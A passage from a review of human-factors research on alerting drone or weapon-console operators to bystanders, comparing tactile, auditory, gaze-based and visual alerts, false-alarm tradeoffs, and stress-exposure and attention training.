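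Moving the eyes also takes time. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pilots' Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*, tested 12 airline and test pilots in an Airbus simulator. Although a bell and a voice announced an engine fire, the pilots responded more slowly with a head-up display (3.98 seconds) than with ordinary instruments (3.57 seconds). For a landing-gear fault, the times were 5.42 and 4.69 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference to the longer movement of head and eyes from the head-up display to the alert. However, every pilot used the ordinary instruments in the morning and the head-up display in the afternoon, so tiredness could also have slowed them.

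Telling operators what to do may be the best way to get them to act on what they notice. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens had 40 pilots fly a simulated approach during which a storm on the navigation map changed course. About 45 seconds later, the pilots had to choose between a short path and a longer, safer one. Half of them also heard a call from air traffic control. When the storm threatened the short path, air traffic control told pilots to take the longer one, and 8 of 10 did so, compared with 4 of the 10 who had to rely on the map. The call did not make pilots fly less accurately.

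With ten pilots in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The call also gave an instruction, so the experiment does not show that a tone would have worked as well. Two pilots stayed on the dangerous path even after a controller told them to leave it.

### Vibrations on the wrist

Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter's *Good vibrations* (1999), the best-known cockpit test of tactile alerts, examined whether pilots would notice when the flight computer changed modes on its own. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in three equal groups. One group saw the standard visual indication, one felt a vibration on the wrist, and one got both.

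The visual group noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one type of change, pilots with the vibrating device responded in about two seconds instead of five. Sarter adds that pilots still detected nearly all the changes by touch when they were busiest, and that their flying and their detection of other aircraft did not get worse. The device vibrated on the inner or outer wrist depending on which of two kinds of change had occurred, and pilots confused the two in only 7 of 168 cases (about 4%).

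Each group had only seven pilots, and the standard indication was a weak comparison because pilots had to look straight at it. In a companion study, Mark Nikolic and Sarter tried more conspicuous visual signals, including a strip of light along the bottom of the screens. Pilots noticed more changes than with the standard indication but still missed a considerable number. In a follow-up, these signals worked less well against a moving background of similar colours, such as drone video.

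US Army researchers have found a smaller advantage for touch. In a 2005 study by Andrea Krausman and colleagues, platoon leaders responded faster to tactile alerts than to visual ones, but no faster than to sounds. They rated the tactile alerts the most helpful. Another 2005 study, by Terrence and colleagues, did find that people perceived the direction of a vibration faster and more accurately than that of a sound. Combining touch and sound may be better still. *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation* reports faster detection in a simulated piloting task when the two were presented together, and no evidence that this harmed the piloting.

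Tactile and auditory alerts may also leave attention spread more widely than a visual marker does. In *The Spatial Resolution of Crossmodal Attention*, visual attention extended about twice as far sideways after a tactile cue as after a visual one, and about four times as far after a sound. If this holds for drone video, a vibration that directed the operator's attention to the vehicle would be less likely than a tight box to make the operator miss the person walking beside it.

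### A vest that indicates where the hazard is

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that support the use of tactile cues. In one, adding tactile information improved performance, most of all under high workload. In the other, vibration worked better than visual signals for telling drivers to take over from an automated car during visually demanding tasks. The paper does not give the size of either effect.

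In an experiment published in October 2026, 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They used camera views alone, a vibrating vest alone with the screens switched off, or both. The location of each vibration on the body matched the direction of an approaching vehicle. Participants then rated their own awareness of the situation.

When people monitored the drone, their average awareness score was 16.0 with the cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not they also had the cameras. Across the car and drone trials, scores were significantly higher with the vest alone (p = 0.007) and with the vest and cameras (p = 0.004) than with the cameras alone. Workload ratings hardly differed.

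These scores are participants' ratings of their own awareness, not detection rates. Participants also reported how many hazards there were and where they came from, but Wang and colleagues do not say how often they were right. A one-second sound announced the hazards in every condition, so nobody had to notice them by touch. Oddly, people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people watching four camera views. An earlier comparison that the paper cites found that this questionnaire tracks confidence more closely than accurate knowledge, and an operator who is confident but wrong about the scene is a danger to bystanders.

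### Alarms and vibrations that people miss

In 2014, Dehais and colleagues reported that 11 of 28 pilots missed a landing-gear alarm in a simulator while coping with wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. All of them noticed the same alarm on a landing without wind shear. Missing the alarm was a case of inattentional deafness, even though designers had meant the sound to be impossible to ignore. Zheng and colleagues cite an older study in which 12 pilots using head-up displays missed 9 of 36 alerts during approach and landing.

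Touch has the same weakness. Sandra Murphy and Polly Dalton found in 2016 that people were less sensitive to a brief vibration during a harder visual search. Sklar and Sarter's pilots sometimes missed vibrations when the arm wearing the device was busy with the controls, and aircraft vibration could also mask a signal. An operator in a quiet cabin would not have the masking problem, but a sensor operator steering a camera by hand might well miss a buzz on that wrist.

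These results are compatible with the near-perfect detection that Sklar and Sarter found. Their pilots were waiting for the vibrations, which came repeatedly. According to Sarter, people detect a signal better when it comes through the sense they expect, and worse when it comes through another. A weapon operator who feels an alert once a month would be much less ready for it.

### Alerts that depend on where the operator looks

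Gaze-based guidance uses an eye tracker to decide whether an alert is necessary. If the operator is already looking at the right place, the console gives no alert. This should reduce clutter, because the operator gets fewer reminders of things they have already seen.

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested the idea in a simulated command centre with 25 students, most of whom had some military training. Each played a commander using drones to protect a convoy. A message, a colour change or a blinking red box appeared on the main display if the commander did not look at an important change within three seconds. Each student did one mission with these cues and one without. Mission scores depended mainly on the convoy's remaining health and the time taken.

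The cues improved the score overall (p = 0.013). But students who first did the mission without cues improved greatly when they received the cues, while those who started with cues scored about the same in both missions (p = 0.770). Jei and colleagues suggest that people may benefit more from the cues once they know the task.

Practice is a simpler explanation. Suppose the cues add 10 points and a second attempt adds 10 points. Students who get the cues on their second attempt gain 20 points. Those who get them on their first lose 10 points when the cues are removed but gain 10 from practice, so their score stays the same, even though the cues help everybody equally. The published result fits this explanation as well as the researchers' own, so it is not good evidence that novices gain nothing from the cues.

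More puzzlingly, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Some may have read the messages without realising they were a special feature. Jei and colleagues also suggest that unnoticed cues may have influenced decisions, but they did not test this. The cues did not significantly shorten the time to a first decision after an interruption.

*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, June 2026), a second paper from the same laboratory, reports a separate experiment on the same simulator. The experiment compared visual cues alone with visual cues plus a beep and a spoken message, in 35 people. The participants in both experiments were cadets and veterans recruited at a large university in the south-western United States, so some people may have taken part in both.

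| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 35 |
| Comparison | No cues or visual cues | Visual cues or visual cues with sound |
| Mission score | Better with cues | 8.8 points higher with sound, out of 100 (p = 0.049) |
| Speed of decisions | No significant difference in time to first decision | No sign of quicker decisions |

With sound, people noticed 64.3% of major events before any alert appeared, compared with 45.8% without it. The sound cannot have directed them to events it had not yet signalled, but it may have made them more watchful in general. Jei and colleagues suggest that it raised arousal to a more useful level, though they did not measure arousal. If they are right, the inverted U implies that the same beep could worsen the performance of an operator who is already highly aroused.

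The alerts in the June experiment appeared when people overlooked an event or failed to act on it promptly. They appeared about equally often with and without sound, although people with sound noticed more of the events. Evidently many of them noticed events but did not act on them quickly. Jei and colleagues recommend that alerts suggest possible actions as well as announce the event. At a weapon console, a suggestion to hold fire would be fairly safe, but a suggestion to attack could produce the automation bias seen when people follow wrong target cues.

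The evidence for sound's advantage in the mission score is weak. The effect is barely statistically significant, and it comes from a model that the researchers selected from many candidates. That model also treats each person's two missions as if different people had flown them.

### Taking the picture away

If an operator cannot stop looking at the vehicle, the console could hide it from view for a moment. Dehais and colleagues' 2011 robot experiment, which briefly replaced the video with an explanation, suggests that this can work.

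However, every group that received the explanation also lost the picture, so the experiment cannot show that removing the picture was necessary. Text in the middle of the video might have been enough, because people were already looking there.

The robot's operators lost sight of the scene for four seconds. In that time, a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres, and a child can run out of a doorway. Because of change blindness, the operator may not notice the child when the picture returns. The interruption would be especially dangerous while a sensor operator was guiding a missile. It is safest before the operator approves an attack, when a delay does the least harm. Even then, a four-second delay might harm a patrol under fire.

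### False alarms, annoyance and silence

Software can alert an operator only to bystanders it has recognised. Suppose it recognises 60% of the people who walk into danger, and the operator responds correctly to every alert they notice. If a vibration raises the share of alerts noticed from 83% to 100%, roughly the improvement in Sklar and Sarter's experiment, the share of people protected by the alert rises from about 50% to 60%. The other 40% trigger no alert, and an operator who has learned to rely on alerts may take the absence of one as evidence that the road is empty.

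More sensitive software would recognise more people but produce more false alarms. Suppose bystanders are near 10 of every 1,000 vehicles.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who trigger an alert | 90% | 70% |
| Empty scenes that trigger an alert | 5% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts | About 50 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15% | 41% |
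| Bystanders who trigger nothing | 1 | 3 |

With the sensitive setting, an operator would learn that alerts are usually wrong and might start to ignore them all. The cautious setting produces a fifth as many false alarms but triples the number of bystanders who trigger no alert.

One compromise is to signal how likely the hazard is. Sarter describes likelihood alarms, which indicate that a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, these were better than ordinary alarms at helping people decide whether to interrupt their task. A console could use a light tap for "possible" and a strong one for "certain". The signals have to stay simple, though. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues found that sweeping vibrations worked for one hazard but confused people when there were several.

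Jei and colleagues cite several studies in which very conspicuous cues annoyed people or made them perform worse. Their own participants reported no annoyance, but this is only weakly reassuring because 88% of them did not notice the cues. It is also little evidence of how people would react over an eight-hour shift, since the two missions together took less than an hour.

### Alerts under threat

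The cockpit, vest and command-centre experiments varied workload, displays or interruptions. They put nobody in danger and did not try to make anyone fear for another person. The wind shear in Dehais and colleagues' simulator came closest to a threat, but it also gave the pilots more to do.

Attentional control theory suggests that anxiety could make an operator quicker to notice a beep or a buzz, because both are hard to ignore, but slower to work out what it means and less able to return to the task afterwards. If so, a study that measured only detection would overstate how well alerts work for frightened operators. Plain words such as "person, lower left" would need less interpretation than a vibration code.

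### The alerts on the example console

The person at the edge of the frame and the aircraft's altitude need different kinds of alert.

| Remedy | Person at the frame edge | Aircraft's altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration on the left or right | Draws attention to the correct side, but does not identify the person as a civilian | Signals that something is wrong, but the operator has to remember what the vibration means |
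| Spoken message | Gives the location quickly, but competes with the patrol's radio calls | Can name the conflict and the check to make, with the same competition |
| Gaze-based marking | Marks a recognised person whom the operator has not looked at | May fail if the operator looks only at the label beside the number |
| Brief removal of the video | Hides the person along with the vehicle | Frees the operator to look at the track display |

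Gaze-based marking has a weakness in both cases, because people can look straight at something and not notice it. The January system gave no alert when the commander was already looking at the relevant area. The June system was safer in this respect because it also gave an alert when the commander did not act.

A gaze-based system could remind the operator when they have not looked at part of the video, such as the lower left, for 20 seconds. It would not need to recognise anybody to do this, so it would give some protection to a person the software had missed, though many of the reminders would be about empty ground. The 2026 experiments did not test such a reminder.

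Software can detect the altitude problem much more reliably than it can detect a civilian in the video, because the aircraft's height, civilian code and label are already in the system. A simple rule could compare them and announce any conflict. The civilian may be only a few pixels wide, and an alert based on the video cannot help if the operator has zoomed in so far that the civilian is outside the picture.

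## Training people to keep scanning under stress

An alert helps only with hazards that the software recognises. The operator has to keep checking the display unprompted for everything else, which is harder under threat. Trainers have tried preparing people for stress in general and teaching them where to look. Both kinds of training improve performance in experiments, but the experiments rarely measured whether people noticed more of the cues they would otherwise neglect.

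### Three phases of stress exposure training

Stress exposure training prepares people to do a job they already know in frightening or chaotic conditions. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, divide it into three phases:

1. Information. Trainees learn how stress is likely to feel, what will probably happen around them, and what they can do about it. An operator might learn that a pounding heart is normal and that radio calls will pile up during an attack.
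2. Skills. Trainees practise ways of coping, such as controlling their breathing and replacing worries with thoughts about the task. They also practise the skills the job requires, such as doing two tasks at once.
3. Rehearsal. Trainees use these skills in realistic exercises while the instructor raises the stress step by step.

The information phase is based on the idea that unfamiliar sensations distract people from the task. Inzana and colleagues tested this in 1996 with a computer-based decision task. Among people who worked under high stress, those who had received the information made fewer errors and reported less anxiety than those who had not.

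The third phase increases stress gradually as a compromise. Severe stress at the start can stop people learning the task, and trainees who keep failing may lose confidence. But people who practise only in calm conditions may not be ready for stress. Zakay and Wooler found in 1984 that calm practice improved decisions made in calm conditions but not under time pressure.

The three phases come from stress inoculation training, which Donald Meichenbaum and Roy Cameron developed in the early 1970s to treat phobias. Therapists later used it for pain and anger, often with one patient at a time. Driskell and Johnston kept the structure but shifted the emphasis from relieving distress to doing a job well.

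The US Navy studied the method in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Johnston and Paris trace the programme to the Vincennes shootdown and to an incident involving the frigate USS Stark. The Stark's crew made nearly the opposite mistake in 1987, when they failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft whose two missiles killed 37 sailors. Training that only made crews slower to fire would not have helped the Stark, though it might have saved the airliner. Johnston and Paris report that stress exposure training, team leader training and critical thinking training all improved performance.

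Another result from these researchers complicates the case for training operators to take a second look. In 1997, Johnston, Driskell and Salas trained some people to consider few options, search for information unsystematically and review little before deciding. On a realistic task, these people did better than others who used a more analytic method. The less analytic method may work well when time is short and most of the cues agree, but an operator who learned it too well could approve an attack without comparing the aircraft's altitude with its label.

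### Less anxiety and better performance

Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. They report each effect as a correlation, *r*, between receiving the training and doing better on the outcome. The last column below gives the equivalent difference in standard deviations, 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), which assumes groups of equal size.

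| Outcome | Number of tests | *r* | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the particular task | 19 | 0.509 | 1.18 |
| Less state anxiety | 40 | 0.373 | 0.80 |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.296 | 0.62 |

An improvement of 0.62 standard deviations would be valuable, but the estimate comes from only 11 tests, at most one of which took place outside a laboratory. In nine of the 11, the comparison group had no contact with a trainer, although the two tests that gave both groups equal attention found a similar effect. Many of the 37 studies dealt with fear of exams, public speaking or mathematics. Saunders and colleagues did not analyse the detection of neglected cues separately, so 0.62 is not an estimate of how many more civilians a trained operator would notice.

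Their other results suggest that feeling calmer and performing better are partly separate. Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance. Imagining the stressful situation reduced anxiety about the task more than physically practising the coping skills did, but physical practice improved performance more (*r* = 0.476, compared with 0.157 for imagining). An instructor who relied on an anxiety questionnaire could therefore choose the wrong exercise and train an operator who is calmer but still misses the person on the road.

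Training also improved performance less in larger classes. The line that Saunders and colleagues fitted to the performance results implies no benefit in a class of about 15. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only 11 tests, but it is a reason not to teach a whole squadron at once.

Saunders and colleagues also could not analyse the effect of rehearsal under gradually rising stress, the phase of training that most resembles combat, because too few studies in their meta-analysis had used it.

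*Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a later meta-analysis of practice under stress that includes sport and law enforcement, reports an average benefit of 0.67 standard deviations after the removal of an outlier (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.12). Both novices and experienced people benefited. But the training does not always work. In a 1996 review of 37 studies of three-phase training, Johnston and Cannon-Bowers found a significant improvement in performance in 67% of them.

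### New stressors, new tasks and a real aircraft

No simulator can reproduce everything an operator will face, so stress training is of limited use unless its benefits carry over to new conditions. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, measured people's performance before training, after it, and again with a stressor or task they had not trained for. The benefits remained with both the new stressor and the new task.

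Driskell and Johnston describe two experiments. In one, people who had trained with noise switched to time pressure, and those who had trained under time pressure switched to noise. In the other, people trained on one task and then did a different one. Some of the improvement after training may have come from repeating the work. Noise and time pressure are also much more similar to each other than either is to the fear that a patrol will die.

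McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) went further in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* by testing people in the air. They randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to learn a simulated flying task with or without stress training. The stress-trained group was advised to breathe normally, ignore the distraction, and pay close attention to the flight figures they had to maintain, and then practised with one foot in ice water. Afterwards, everyone flew a small aircraft for 15 minutes beside an instructor who did not know which training they had received. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly and got better ratings.

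This result is encouraging because the stress of ice water has little in common with the stress of flying for the first time. But the trainees wore blinders that hid the outside view and every instrument except the main flight display. They had learned to concentrate on one display, and the test could not show whether they would miss information elsewhere.

The US Army has also used stress exposure training. Johnston and Patton (2022), in *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*, studied squads in a three-day course. Their hypotheses concerned the soldiers' stress reactions, attitudes towards the team and learning, all of which could improve without the squad noticing more civilians.

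### Practice at looking

Other trainers work on attention directly. In a 1991 experiment by Robert Singer and colleagues, people learned when and why attention wanders during a task, practised bringing it back, and then performed better in noise. The method is a reasonable model for training operators, as long as the instructor counts the edge of the frame and the altitude as part of the task. If the task is only to follow the vehicle, the training would teach them to treat the person on foot as a distraction.

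In 2011, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans tested the effect of practising under anxiety on 27 police officers. Some practised shooting at an opponent who fired back, and the rest practised without that threat. Before training, anxiety made both groups less accurate. After training, anxiety no longer reduced the accuracy of the officers who had practised under threat, and this was still true four months later. Changes in where these officers looked may partly explain the result. But the officers had to hit an opponent, so the experiment is better evidence about keeping attention on a known threat than about finding an unexpected person.

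In a 2012 study, Joan Vickers and William Lewinski compared members of an emergency response team with new officers as a person turned round holding either a gun or a phone. The experienced officers looked at the place where the object would appear before it came into view. When it was a phone, 18.2% of them fired, compared with 61.5% of the new officers. Selection and years of experience could account for much of this difference, so the study does not prove that teaching officers where to look would have the same effect.

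Martaindale (2021), in *Improving the Accuracy of Firearm Identification in a Dynamic Use of Force*, tested firearm identification training in a randomized trial with 87 criminal justice students. Half spent about 20 minutes judging whether pictures and videos showed a gun or a harmless object. The exercises began with objects on a blank background and ended with men turning around or pulling something from a pocket. The students learned immediately whether each answer was right and could study the picture for as long as they liked, but nobody told them where to look. The other half did equivalent exercises with vowels and consonants.

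The next day, both groups had a short refresher and then watched ten life-sized police training videos while wearing an eye tracker.

| | Gun practice | Letter practice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 44 |
| Total errors | 22 | 61 |
| Errors as a share of all judgements | 5% | 14% |
| Average time to look at the object | 0.39 seconds | 0.46 seconds |
| Average time to announce a gun | 0.36 seconds | 0.40 seconds |

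The difference in errors, 0.95 standard deviations, is large for so little training. The students with gun practice also looked at the object 0.07 seconds sooner, but that is only about two frames of the eye tracker's video. They did not announce guns reliably faster.

Martaindale's error count combines harmless objects that students called guns with guns that they failed to report, so it does not show how much the training would protect people holding phones and how much it would protect officers facing gunmen. The trial also did not vary stress, so it cannot show whether people can still use the skill when afraid. A pistol in a life-sized video is much easier to examine than a rifle on a drone feed.

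Some attention training for soldiers has been designed to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder rather than to improve scanning. In a randomized trial published in 2016 by Ilan Wald and colleagues, Israeli infantry soldiers practised directing their attention towards threats before going into combat, and the training reduced their risk of the disorder. That is a good reason to offer such training, but it is not evidence that soldiers will notice more of what is around them.

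### What faster weapon detection could cost

Practice at finding weapons could make an operator less likely to see a bystander. Every exercise in Martaindale's gun practice concerned an object or the man carrying it, and trainees would have earned no credit for noticing anyone else. After enough of this practice, operators may expect useful information around a suspect's hands rather than at the edge of the frame.

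Weapon practice could also help bystanders if operators finished examining the suspect sooner and used the time saved to look around. In Martaindale's trial, however, that time was too short for even one extra look elsewhere.

None of these trials measured whether training made people more likely to miss bystanders. Martaindale's test videos contained several actors, so his recordings might show whether gun practice made students look less at the others. He recommends adding bystanders to future versions of the exercises. If his 87-person trial were repeated with one unexpected bystander shown to each student, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30% to 60%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%.

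Whether gun practice would do more harm than good depends on how often bystanders are present. Imagine 1,000 possible attacks, in 100 of which the suspect is holding something harmless. If practice reduced mistakes about the object from 14% to 5%, it would prevent nine mistakes. If bystanders were present in 50 of the 1,000 cases and operators normally missed them in 30% of those 50, the miss rate would have to rise to 48% to cancel the benefit. If bystanders were present in 200 cases, a rise to 34.5% would be enough. Gun practice might therefore reduce mistaken attacks on an isolated road but increase them near a market.

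A better course for operators would include scenes in which they should stop because of someone well away from the weapon. It should also have operators practise together the tasks they do together at work. Driskell and Johnston cite research in which extensive practice on two tasks separately did not help people do them together. An operator who has practised following vehicles and checking tracks on separate days may still neglect one of them when a patrol comes under fire.

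Instructors could also drill operators in a fixed scanning routine, because well-practised habits demand less attention. However, people who repeat a response many times may persist with it after it stops being correct. An operator could also glance at all four corners of the video on schedule without taking anything in. Instructors would therefore need to place people and contradictory data in unpredictable positions and check that operators report them.

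### How long the benefits last

The four-month interval in Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans's study is long for this research. Martaindale tested students a day after their main practice and immediately after a refresher, and he says officers might need to repeat the training. McClernon and colleagues' trainees had a break of about ten minutes before leaving for the aircraft. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* calls for more retention tests and for measurements in real life.

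Extra repetition can make some military skills last. In a 1982 study by Schendel and Hagman, soldiers who kept practising taking apart and reassembling a machine gun after they were proficient made 65% fewer errors than a control group eight weeks later. That task has the same steps every time, so the result may not apply to scanning a display, where a civilian can appear anywhere. To find out how often to repeat scanning practice, an armed force would have to test its own operators after several weeks of ordinary shifts.

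### A second person to watch for civilians

A commander could assign a second person to watch only for civilians instead of training one operator to look for everything. If threat narrows attention to whatever a person is prioritizing, danger might even help the second watcher notice a figure at the edge of the frame.

The training trials above did not test this alternative, and its value would depend on whether the second watcher can warn the operator in time as well as notice bystanders. Suppose the operator misses 40% of bystanders, and the second watcher notices 80% of those but warns the operator in time about only 70% of the ones noticed. The share of bystanders the operator doesn't learn about in time would fall from 40% to about 18%. If every warning arrived in time, it would fall to 8%. The benefit would be smaller if both people tended to miss the same faint figures.

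Giving someone a monitoring role does not guarantee that they will perform it. In 1978, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem. Driskell and Johnston note that the captain was preoccupied and that neither the first officer nor the flight engineer monitored him, as their jobs required. A civilian watcher could be drawn into the hunt for a gunman in the same way, especially if everyone hears the patrol's radio calls over their headsets.

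Driskell, Salas and Johnston found in 1997 that stress made members of three-person teams think less about the team and more about their own part of the task. Teamwork training may reduce this effect. In a follow-up experiment, teams that learned how stress affects teamwork, practised giving one another feedback, and rehearsed in a realistic simulation performed better under stress than untrained teams. A weapon crew should also rehearse having the person monitoring the displays interrupt an attack that everyone else wants to continue.
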